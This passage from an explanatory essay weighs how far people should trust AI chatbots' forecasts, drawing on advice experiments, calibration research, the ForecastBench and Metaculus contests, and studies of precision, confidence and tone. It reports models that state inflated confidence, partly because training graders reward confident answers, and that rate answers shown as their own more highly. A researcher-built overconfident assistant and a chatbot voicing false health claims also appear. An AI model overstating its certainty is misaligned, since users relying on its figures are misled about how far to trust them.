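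Investors gave less weight to the AI's forecast than to the same number and text from Goldman Sachs analysts, but this was not necessarily under-trust. If the analysts forecast the market better than an AI, a reader should give their 5% more weight than the AI's 5%. One forecast for one year can't show who is better, so the experiments don't establish which weight was closer to right.

### Forecasting with a good assistant and a bad one

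In the experiments so far, people saw a number and revised their estimates. Chatbot users can also argue with the chatbot, ask for reasons and request another figure. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) let 991 online participants do that while forecasting six real quantities. The experiment ran on 21 November 2023 and the answers became known in late December or shortly after, so neither the participants nor the chatbot could look them up. The best forecasters had a chance to win one of three $100 prizes.

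The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month. The researchers instructed the first, the careful assistant, to work like a superforecaster, one of the few people who forecast exceptionally well. Its instructions were to start from how often similar things had happened, adjust for the present case and give a range. They instructed the second, the overconfident assistant, to express too much certainty and neglect how often similar things had happened, while still giving specific numbers. The control group used an older, weaker model that would chat but gave no forecasts.

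When asked the six questions directly, the careful assistant was more accurate than the overconfident one on all of them. The overconfident assistant's forecasts were all too high, two of them by more than 300%. The table lists the assistants' errors alongside the average errors of the people in each group. The researchers trimmed extreme values and expressed people's errors in units of the control group's spread on each question.

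| Quantity forecast | Careful assistant's own miss | Overconfident assistant's own miss | People's error, control | People's error, careful assistant | People's error, overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones transport index | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
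| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Roubles per dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Averaged over the six questions, people who used the careful assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people who used the overconfident one made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants was small enough to be due to chance.

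The Bitcoin question strongly affected that result. It asked how many calculations per second the network's computers perform, an enormous number, and many people seem to have answered with Bitcoin's price in dollars instead. The median answer was about 100,000 times higher in the overconfident assistant's group, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant cut errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the gap between them was no longer likely to be chance. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one, but it helps explain the original result.

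A flawed adviser can help someone who knows almost nothing about the question. Few people know how many commercial flights operate worldwide on a given day, and a figure that is 46% too high still beats a guess that is off by a factor of ten. By the formula for the warranted weight, an adviser whose typical error is a tenth of the person's own deserves a weight of 0.99, even if an expert would do much better. A flawed adviser can make estimates worse when people can already estimate the quantity well. The exchange rate was easy to look up, and people with the overconfident assistant did slightly worse on it than the control group, though the gap could be chance. The flat buyer's 2% is closer to this second case if she has followed local prices for years.

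Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that people improved because discussing numbers and uncertainty back and forth made them think harder, whichever assistant they had. This may well have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the figures, because the control chatbot offered neither.

Smaller errors don't rule out over-trust. People could have given the overconfident assistant nearly twice the weight it deserved and still beaten the control group. There is a hint that they did in the groups' median forecasts, which show how each group does as a crowd. Without the Bitcoin question, the median's average error was 0.11 with the careful assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the overconfident assistant. The overconfident assistant had probably kept individuals from making wild guesses while pulling the typical forecast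 upwards, away from the truth. Because it erred in the same direction for everyone, the errors did not cancel out across the crowd. But with the Bitcoin question included, the overconfident assistant's group had the most accurate median of the three, so this evidence is fragile.

More skilled forecasters gained at least as much from the assistants as less skilled ones did, and they were not noticeably better at resisting the bad assistant. The comparison is rough because the researchers judged skill from only a few short questions.

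The chatbot had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so its forecasts for December relied on information at least seven months old. A current chatbot that searches the news would deserve more weight on such questions, so the weight people gave GPT-4 Turbo is a poor guide to whether they would give a newer model too much. The experiment also can't show whether people would have done better without a chatbot, because the control group had one too.

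### Sorting the results

The experiments divide mainly according to whether the researchers measured accuracy as well as influence.

| Experiment | What the adviser gave | How far people followed it | Over-trust or under-trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sinchaisri, one adviser | Researchers' numbers for a forecasting game | 0.41 for personal AI, 0.44 for expert | Can't say |
| Liu and Sinchaisri, two AIs | Researchers' numbers for a forecasting game | About a third of the weight stayed on the first forecast | Probably under-trust where the researchers compared the errors |
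| Fu and Hanaki, fellow students | People's estimates of existing facts | 0.33 | Under-trust |
| Fu and Hanaki, ChatGPT | A chatbot's estimates of existing facts | 0.59, then 0.51 in 2025 | About right, or slight over-trust at first |
| Musso and Kappes, as Antipov describes | Investment recommendations | AI and human about equal | Can't say |
| Verdickt and Stradi, University of Auckland | One market forecast under three labels | Less when AI was involved | Can't say |
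| Schoenegger and colleagues, careful assistant | A chatbot's live forecasts | Not measured as a weight | Can't say |
| Schoenegger and colleagues, overconfident assistant | A chatbot's live forecasts | Not measured as a weight | A fragile hint of over-trust |

The clearest cases are of under-trust, either in fellow students' estimates or in numbers that the researchers wrote. The closest case to over-trust in a chatbot's forecasts involves an assistant that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Schoenegger and colleagues could have measured over-trust directly by also asking people for a forecast before they opened the chatbot.

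## How accurate chatbots' probabilities are

Several groups have measured how accurate AI systems' probabilities are, which most of the experiments on advice did not do. In 2026 the best forecasting systems, which combine language models with web searches and repeated forecasts, did about as well as the best human forecasters on questions about public events. Most people never use these systems and instead get a single reply from a general chatbot. There is less evidence on the accuracy of those replies, and it is less favorable.

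### How a model comes to write "70%"

Suppose the flat buyer asks for the chance that prices in her city will rise by more than 3% next year, and the chatbot answers 70%. A weather service that announces a 70% chance of rain has usually run a computer model of the atmosphere many times and found rain in about 70% of the runs. A language model builds its reply one short piece of text at a time, without any such count. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, and the software usually picks one at random according to those odds.

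When a chatbot reaches the figure in its reply, it might have a 30% chance of writing "70", 25% of writing "65" and 15% of writing "75", with the rest spread over other numbers. A buyer who asks twice may therefore get two answers, and rewording the question changes the odds again. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which can give the figure a better basis, but they still generate the figure from the text before it. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, allows for this variation in the simple bots it runs for comparison by having each one forecast a question five times and submit a combination of the answers.

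The percentage a chatbot writes may also not match other measures of its confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six downloadable models on factual multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They measured each model's confidence in every possible answer in three ways: the probability it gave to the word "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it wrote, and a phrase it chose between "very low" and "very high". They then sorted the answers by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy. For the larger of two Llama 3.1 models from Meta, used as a chatbot, the average gap was 11 percentage points for the probability of "true", 41 for the written percentage and 45 for the phrases.

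### Why stated confidence runs high

Companies first train a chatbot's underlying model to continue text of every kind, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared their six models before and after the further training, this time using the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points. Putting the question in a chat format widened the gap by another 2.7 points. They cite earlier work by Leng and colleagues (2025), which suggests that one reason is that the automatic graders used in this training often favour confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

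A model is also more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. The researchers showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They varied only whether the answer appeared in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. All six models were more confident in their "own" answer by all three methods. The average increase was 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for the written percentage and 27 for the phrases. The answers were identical, so the extra confidence was not evidence that they were correct. Moving the answer into the user's message narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Anyone can do the same by pasting a chatbot's forecast into a new conversation and asking about it.

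Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for what inflates confidence ratings inside two small models. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Where a model had been confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the right one, left everything else the same, and traced which internal components responded. Removing 3,000 of the connections between components, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated about three quarters of the model's bias towards high ratings. At the best settings, adjusting ten components cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other. The adjustment came after the models had answered, so it changed only the ratings. The stated confidence therefore depends heavily on internal components that have little to do with whether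 the answer is right.

Both teams used factual questions and models much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the sizes of these gaps do not carry over to forecasts, though the direction may. When Metaculus asked builders of forecasting bots what they had learned in spring 2026, guarding against overconfidence was a recurring theme.

### Calibration and the Brier score

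Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a chatbot gives 100 events a 70% chance and about 70 of them happen, its 70% forecasts are well calibrated. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

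A chatbot might give a 95% chance to an event whose true chance is 80%. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825. A forecast of 80% would have a lower expected score, 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

If the true chance is p and the stated chance is q, the same sum gives

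expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and is 0.16 here. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, here 0.15², or 0.0225. Because the penalty is small compared with the part due to chance, researchers need many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly overconfident one. The error can still have a large practical effect, since someone who believes the 95% forecast prepares for failure one time in twenty when it actually happens one time in five.

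A useful forecaster has to be well calibrated and also tell likely events from unlikely ones. In the bot tournament that Metaculus ran in spring 2026, 33% of the yes-or-no questions turned out "yes". A forecaster who answered 33% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.22, barely better than always answering 50%.

### ForecastBench and the finding of parity

The standard for human accuracy comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock's later research team, the Good Judgment Project, ran large forecasting tournaments and called the participants who consistently did best "superforecasters".

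ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions about things nobody yet knows, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on the dollar works as a forecast of about 70%.

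The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and has several models make forecasts before another model assesses their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

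The claim of parity rests on p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two sides were equally good. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are well above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a gap real. But failing to find a gap doesn't prove that none exists, and the institute called parity only "likely". It added that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, that the ranking could change as more outcomes become known, and that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

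### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares improving AI models with people who forecast once, two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its objection is factually sound. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a detailed reanalysis of the benchmark, counts 39 superforecasters who answered a single round on 21 July 2024. They worked largely alone and with little updating, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment also cites trials in which teams beat individuals.

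The people and the newer systems also answered different questions. For market questions, the institute adjusts for this by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's, which measures how much each forecaster improved on the market. The superforecasters' Brier score on the 57 market questions with known outcomes was 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market, an improvement of 0.0173. Cassi's system improved on the market by 0.0220 on the questions it answered. Dominus found that correcting for the superforecasters' mix of easy and hard questions barely changed their result.

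The adjustment cannot show how well people would forecast today, working in teams and using AI tools. It also cannot show whether prediction markets have become harder to beat since 2024, which would mean that the benchmark overstates how well the humans forecast. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Copying the market

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems repeat market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. The institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

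Dominus compared 527 entries with the market, using 423,396 forecasts whose outcomes were known by August 2026. The market price was clearly more accurate than 442 of them. No entry was clearly more accurate than the market after a correction for running 527 tests, some of which will look good by luck. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Tested on their own, both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus argues that this is a fair test because others had singled them out beforehand.

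This count makes the forecasters look a little worse than they were. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the forecasters were given, but the scoring uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Even when measured against the price they saw, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better, so about three quarters could have matched or improved their market score by submitting that price.

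The superforecasters also saw the market prices on all 90 of their market questions, and some wrote that they had used them. The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison between people and machines, but a high score on market questions shows less independent judgement than it seems to.

Copying matters less to someone deciding how much weight to give a number than it does in a contest. A chatbot that finds a market price and repeats it gives a good forecast, but the figure adds little for someone who has already checked the market, because it has the same errors. The problem is more serious when the chatbot has no market to copy, as is likely for the flat buyer's question about her own city.

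### Live contests against current human forecasters

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by collecting new human forecasts every season. Its FutureEval tournaments compare AI bots with ten Pro forecasters, whom it chooses for their record on the platform. Wilson (2026) reported the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus picked the ten best bots for the bot team by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

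The score on each question is 100 × ln(bots' probability for the true outcome ÷ Pros' probability for it). A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. The third column of the table converts each season's score into the probability the bots would have given the true outcome on a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave it 70%.

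| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent where Pros gave 70% | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% | No |

The summer gap was close to what two equal teams would produce (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment wrote that the Pros had always led by a large margin. That was true of the results published at the time, but the spring and summer figures have made it out of date.

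Individual Pros still have an edge over bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot, and in summer four did. The Pro team did better on 64% of the shared questions in spring, but the two teams finished nearly level because many of the bots' wins were larger. Bots also vary greatly in quality. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about the same as the ten best bots in 2024.

AI systems have recently placed near the top of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. In the spring 2026 Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and the company Preseen's AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works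 with Preseen, and a year earlier had written that the best models could not compete with top human forecasters on social and political questions. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who comes first, so the repeated high places are better evidence of AI forecasting skill than the win.

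### From forecasting systems to plain chat answers

Nearly all the entries at the top of these tables are forecasting systems. In ForecastBench, the institute's own baseline models come closest to a plain chat answer, since they lack the tools that the other entries use. Dominus reports how they did on market questions, with and without the market price in the prompt. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and always answering 50% gets 50.

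| Forecaster on ForecastBench market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| Baseline models, no market price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models, given the market price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the given price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models were hardly more accurate than a forecaster who never commits to anything. They must sometimes have been right, but bad misses cancelled out most of the gain. When given the price, they became far more accurate but were still less accurate than the price itself, so their adjustments to it reduced accuracy on average. These figures pool 30 runs of various models, and the newest models would probably do better.

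In FutureEval, Metaculus's simple bots go a step beyond a plain chat answer by searching for news, following a prompt of about 30 lines and combining five forecasts. One of them came second out of 96 entries in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the best of them, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173. Models had improved in the meantime, but more elaborate systems had improved faster. In all eight pairs where Metaculus ran the same model with more and less reasoning, the version that reasoned more scored higher. With high reasoning, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points against other simple bots, compared with 4.6 at the standard setting.

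Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. This can be true even though the baseline models do badly, because the two claims describe different uses. A current model that searches the web and reasons at length has most of what a forecasting system has, but the same model lacks the information it most needs when it answers quickly from memory. The same chatbot can therefore give two people probabilities for the same question that deserve very different weights.

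### Interest rates and share prices

Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's decisions since November 2024. The newspaper ran the test on past meetings and took steps to keep the AI from using later information. The AI only matched the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers.

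Good Judgment reports that superforecasters did better than both the market and the AI. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' advantage on this one meeting was tiny. If the market was at 92% and the AI at 88%, their squared errors were 0.0064 and 0.0144, compared with 0 for the superforecasters. A borrower would have made the same choice with any of the three forecasts. A plain chat answer that finds and repeats the market's odds is a good source on a question like this.

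Chatbots are less accurate on share prices. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, relied too heavily on recent returns, so its forecasts were too high for shares that had just risen and too low for those that had just fallen. Newer models may do this less. Asking several times does not correct the error. Many investors make the same mistake unaided, so one who already expects a rise to continue will find that the chatbot agrees, and may take this for independent confirmation. The flat buyer can check for this error by looking up whether the 6% she got is just last year's rise.

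### Which probabilities deserve heavy weight

AI forecasts are most trustworthy when the question is about a public event in the next few months, there is plenty of data or an active market on it, and the forecast comes from a forecasting system or a current chatbot that searches and reasons before it answers. Someone with no special knowledge should move their own estimate most of the way to such a figure. An expert should move less, though given the 2026 results, few people can safely ignore it.

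When a chatbot hasn't run a search, its probabilities deserve little weight on anything that depends on recent news, and very high or very low figures deserve particular caution. If it gives 95% and shows no sign of having looked anything up, studies of stated confidence give reason to expect more than one failure in twenty.

Even good AI systems are weaker on certain kinds of question. Many everyday questions are conditional, such as the chance of losing money on a flat if you buy now. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there believed in November 2026 that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on them. Both people and AI systems also have trouble forecasting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the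 chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year at only 5%, and AI did solve one. A single surprise doesn't prove that 5% was wrong, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

Chatbots' accuracy is hardest to judge on private questions. No tournament covers whether a particular landlord will renew a lease or a particular builder will finish by June, and the chatbot knows little beyond what the user has typed. It can still supply a useful starting point, such as how often building work overruns, but the user usually knows more about the specific case. The flat buyer's 70% falls somewhere between private questions and tournament questions. Her city probably has a published record of house prices, which helps the chatbot, but she is asking about a year ahead, and the questions in the spring tournament all had answers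 within about five months.

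## What in the answer makes a number convincing

How much to trust a chatbot's forecast depends mostly on things that aren't in the answer, such as how often the chatbot has been right about similar questions. The flat buyer has no such record, so she has to judge the 6% by how exact the figure is, how sure the chatbot sounds, how much it writes and how it talks to her. All of these can make a forecast more convincing without making it more accurate. Seeing the figure may also pull her own estimate towards it, even if she decides to ignore it.

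Researchers have studied these effects mostly with other kinds of advice.

| Feature | Whose advice researchers tested | What the advice was about |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | People, simple computer programs, older AI recommendation systems | Distances, prices, products, personal risks |
| High confidence | Fictional human advisers | Share prices, people's weights |
| Length | Chatbots | Factual questions |
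| Detail and tone | A language model's written answers | Factual claims and opinions |
| Conversational manner | A chatbot | Health |
| The number itself (anchoring) | Often no adviser at all | Mostly existing quantities |

Schoenegger and colleagues came closest to testing one of these features on chatbots' forecasts, by telling one of their assistants to sound overconfident. But that assistant also gave different numbers from the careful one, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of sounding sure. For chatbots' forecasts, the effect of every feature in the table is therefore an inference.

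### Exact figures

People tend to take an exact figure as a sign that whoever gave it knows the subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer. In one, volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some to two decimal places (20.85 miles) and others to the nearest mile (21 miles). The volunteers judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident. The other experiment imitated the television game *The Price Is Right*. Volunteers saw price suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some not ($63). According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, they chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given the more exact prices.

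Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a speaker gives as much detail as is useful and no more. If a friend reports a marathon winner's time to the hundredth of a second, you suspect a close finish, because the hundredths would otherwise not be worth mentioning. On this account, exactness should matter only when the speaker has chosen to be exact.

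In one experiment, 112 people estimated what a shop had paid for a DVD drive that sold for either $29.75 or $30. When the price came from the retailer, people put the shop's cost $4.70 below the $29.75 price and $8.20 below the $30 price, so the exact price kept their estimates closer. When a computer program appeared to look up prices at three shops and average them, that difference disappeared, and people put the cost $8.10 below the exact price and $7.60 below the round one.

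Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, found across five studies that people responded better to AI recommendations containing precise numbers, largely because they trusted those recommendations more. The effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was, and the studies predate today's chatbots. By contrast, an older experiment with an online calculator, *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, found that people believed whole-number estimates more readily than ones with decimal places. It is hard to say which result applies to a chatbot, since it is a computer program that answers like a person.

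Whether the decimals seem justified may explain part of this disagreement. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a principle that a figure's precision should match the uncertainty of the outcome, and that people lose credibility when they give a single figure for something nobody can calculate. Readers may know that nobody can work out their personal risk of an illness to a tenth of a percent, but be less sure that nobody can forecast house prices that precisely.

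Trusting an exact figure from a human adviser makes some sense. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's estimates under uncertainty tended to be more accurate when they had more significant figures. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people round when they don't know the exact value, but warns that numbers from machines can imply precision they don't have. A chatbot generates the ".3" in "7.3%" in the same way as the "7", and nothing in that process makes it round when the evidence is weak.

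Suppose prices in the flat buyer's city rose by 11.2%, 2.1%, 9.4%, 5.8% and 8.0% over the past five years, an average of 7.3%. Using only these five numbers, one chatbot forecasts "7.3%" for next year and another forecasts "about 7%". If next year is as variable as the last five, a forecast of 7.3% will typically miss by about 3.85 percentage points, and a forecast of 7% by about 3.86. If "7.3%" influences the buyer more than "about 7%" does, she is giving extra weight to a decimal place that adds almost no accuracy.

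### Sounding sure

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one, and the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed. Stone said in a Wake Forest University announcement that people credit a confident adviser with more correct judgements even when that is untrue. This tendency to treat confidence as evidence of knowledge is called the confidence heuristic.

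Price and Stone's experiments are unusually relevant to the flat buyer because the advice consisted of forecasts, although the advisers were presented as people. A chatbot that gives prices a 90% chance of rising may similarly seem better informed than one that gives them a 65% chance, even when 65% is closer to the truth.

A record of past accuracy can override the effect of an adviser's confidence. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each first estimate, a fictional adviser, said to have seen a full-length picture, gave a ten-pound band and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight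 each time.

When participants got feedback on the advisers' accuracy, confidence helped the accurate advisers, but participants rated confident advisers who were repeatedly wrong low on credibility. In a second study, the researchers either withheld the feedback or charged for it. Confident advisers were then persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the record that would have shown the adviser's mistakes.

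The flat buyer is like the people in the second study. She will get no feedback for a year, and a confident answer makes the work of checking the chatbot's past forecasts seem unnecessary. Someone who asks for tomorrow's temperature every evening is more like the people in the first study, and should soon notice if the chatbot is overconfident.

An adviser's confidence can still be useful if people adjust for how confident that adviser usually sounds. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, when an adviser and a decision-maker are about equally accurate, a difference in their average confidence should not change how much influence the advice has. If a chatbot usually gives 95% confidence and a friend usually gives 75%, but both are right equally often, their advice deserves the same weight. Knowing that the chatbot is more confident than usual on a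 particular question might help, if its accuracy tends to rise with its confidence.

Some people distrust confident forecasters. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who scored as less reflective on a short test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. The confidence heuristic therefore varies between readers, and high confidence from a chatbot could lead some of them to under-trust a good forecast.

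### Length and detail

The flat buyer's 6% came with a paragraph on interest rates and housing supply. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how such explanations affect people's trust in an answer. In their study, 301 people read language models' explanations of their answers to factual questions, then rated the chance that each answer was correct. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and Google's PaLM 2.

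People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each at random, they would have rated the correct answer higher about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers would have picked the correct one about 75 to 78% of the time, so the explanations left out information about reliability that was available inside the models.

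Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers spread them fairly evenly across the models' levels of confidence, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% of the multiple-choice questions right. People used to asking chatbots easier questions could reasonably have expected better.

That objection doesn't affect the test of length, in which 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths for the same pool of questions. For GPT-3.5, long explanations typically had 115 words and short ones 34, while replies with no explanation gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The chance that they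 rated a correct answer above an incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. Each explanation in the experiment had opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence, so the researchers kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at spotting wrong answers. No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

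It also did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they could doubt an answer without having a better one. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Someone who doubts a forecast can use that doubt more easily, by moving her own estimate less far towards it.

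Long answers may convince people because they contain more facts, or because they look more thorough. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, directly varied the amount of information, along with the tone. The 304 participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought factual claims were and how much they agreed with opinions, before and after reading an AI's response to each. Less detailed responses had one citation and one key fact, while more detailed ones had at least two of each and more statistics.

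People moved further towards the AI's position after detailed responses and more often changed sides. Responses in a plain tone, which the model used when nobody asked it to sound sure or unsure, moved people the most, by an average of 15.6 points. Emphatic responses, with phrases such as "undoubtedly", moved them 13.2 points and hedged ones 10.6.

The finding on tone seems to conflict with Price and Stone's, in which people preferred the most confident adviser. But Price and Stone's advisers showed confidence by giving extreme probabilities, while Wu and colleagues used emphatic words. A reader might take "90%" as the result of a calculation and "undoubtedly" as an attempt to persuade, though neither experiment compared these two ways of showing confidence.

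None of this shows that people trusted the AI too much. It was always right on the factual claims, and people's agreement with it rose from 63% before reading its response to 80% afterwards, so they should have moved further toward its view. The extra facts in the detailed responses may have been good reasons to agree. Detail and tone had the strongest effects on people who had been unsure to begin with, which is a concern for anyone who asks for a forecast on a subject they know little about.

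The detail supporting a forecast deserves weight only if a different forecast would have come with different detail. The flat buyer's chatbot could probably have used the same interest rates to argue just as smoothly for 3%. Careful readers can miss this too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on how well an answer read and let well-written errors pass.

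### A conversational manner

A chatbot's manner can make it more credible even when its claims are absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing an AI health assistant. Each person asked it one question from a prepared set and got false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People given a more conversational version of the assistant found the false information more credible.

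Liao and Sundar think that a conversational manner weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them. This could matter for forecasts because a chatbot can mention a buyer's budget and neighbourhood but give a figure that takes neither into account. The experiment measured how credible people found health claims, so how much a friendly manner would affect a numerical estimate is unknown.

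The researchers also tested ways to make people check the information. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some could click a button to check it, some had to click the button before going on, and the rest had no icon or button. The icon alone had no effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

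People who choose to check may be more doubtful to begin with, so the optional button's effect is hard to isolate. The compulsory button avoids that problem. But neither button can show whether checking helps people judge well, because the assistant was always wrong and any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if people came to doubt everything. Checking a forecast is also harder than checking a health claim, since the flat buyer can look up last year's prices but not next year's.

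### The pull of the number itself

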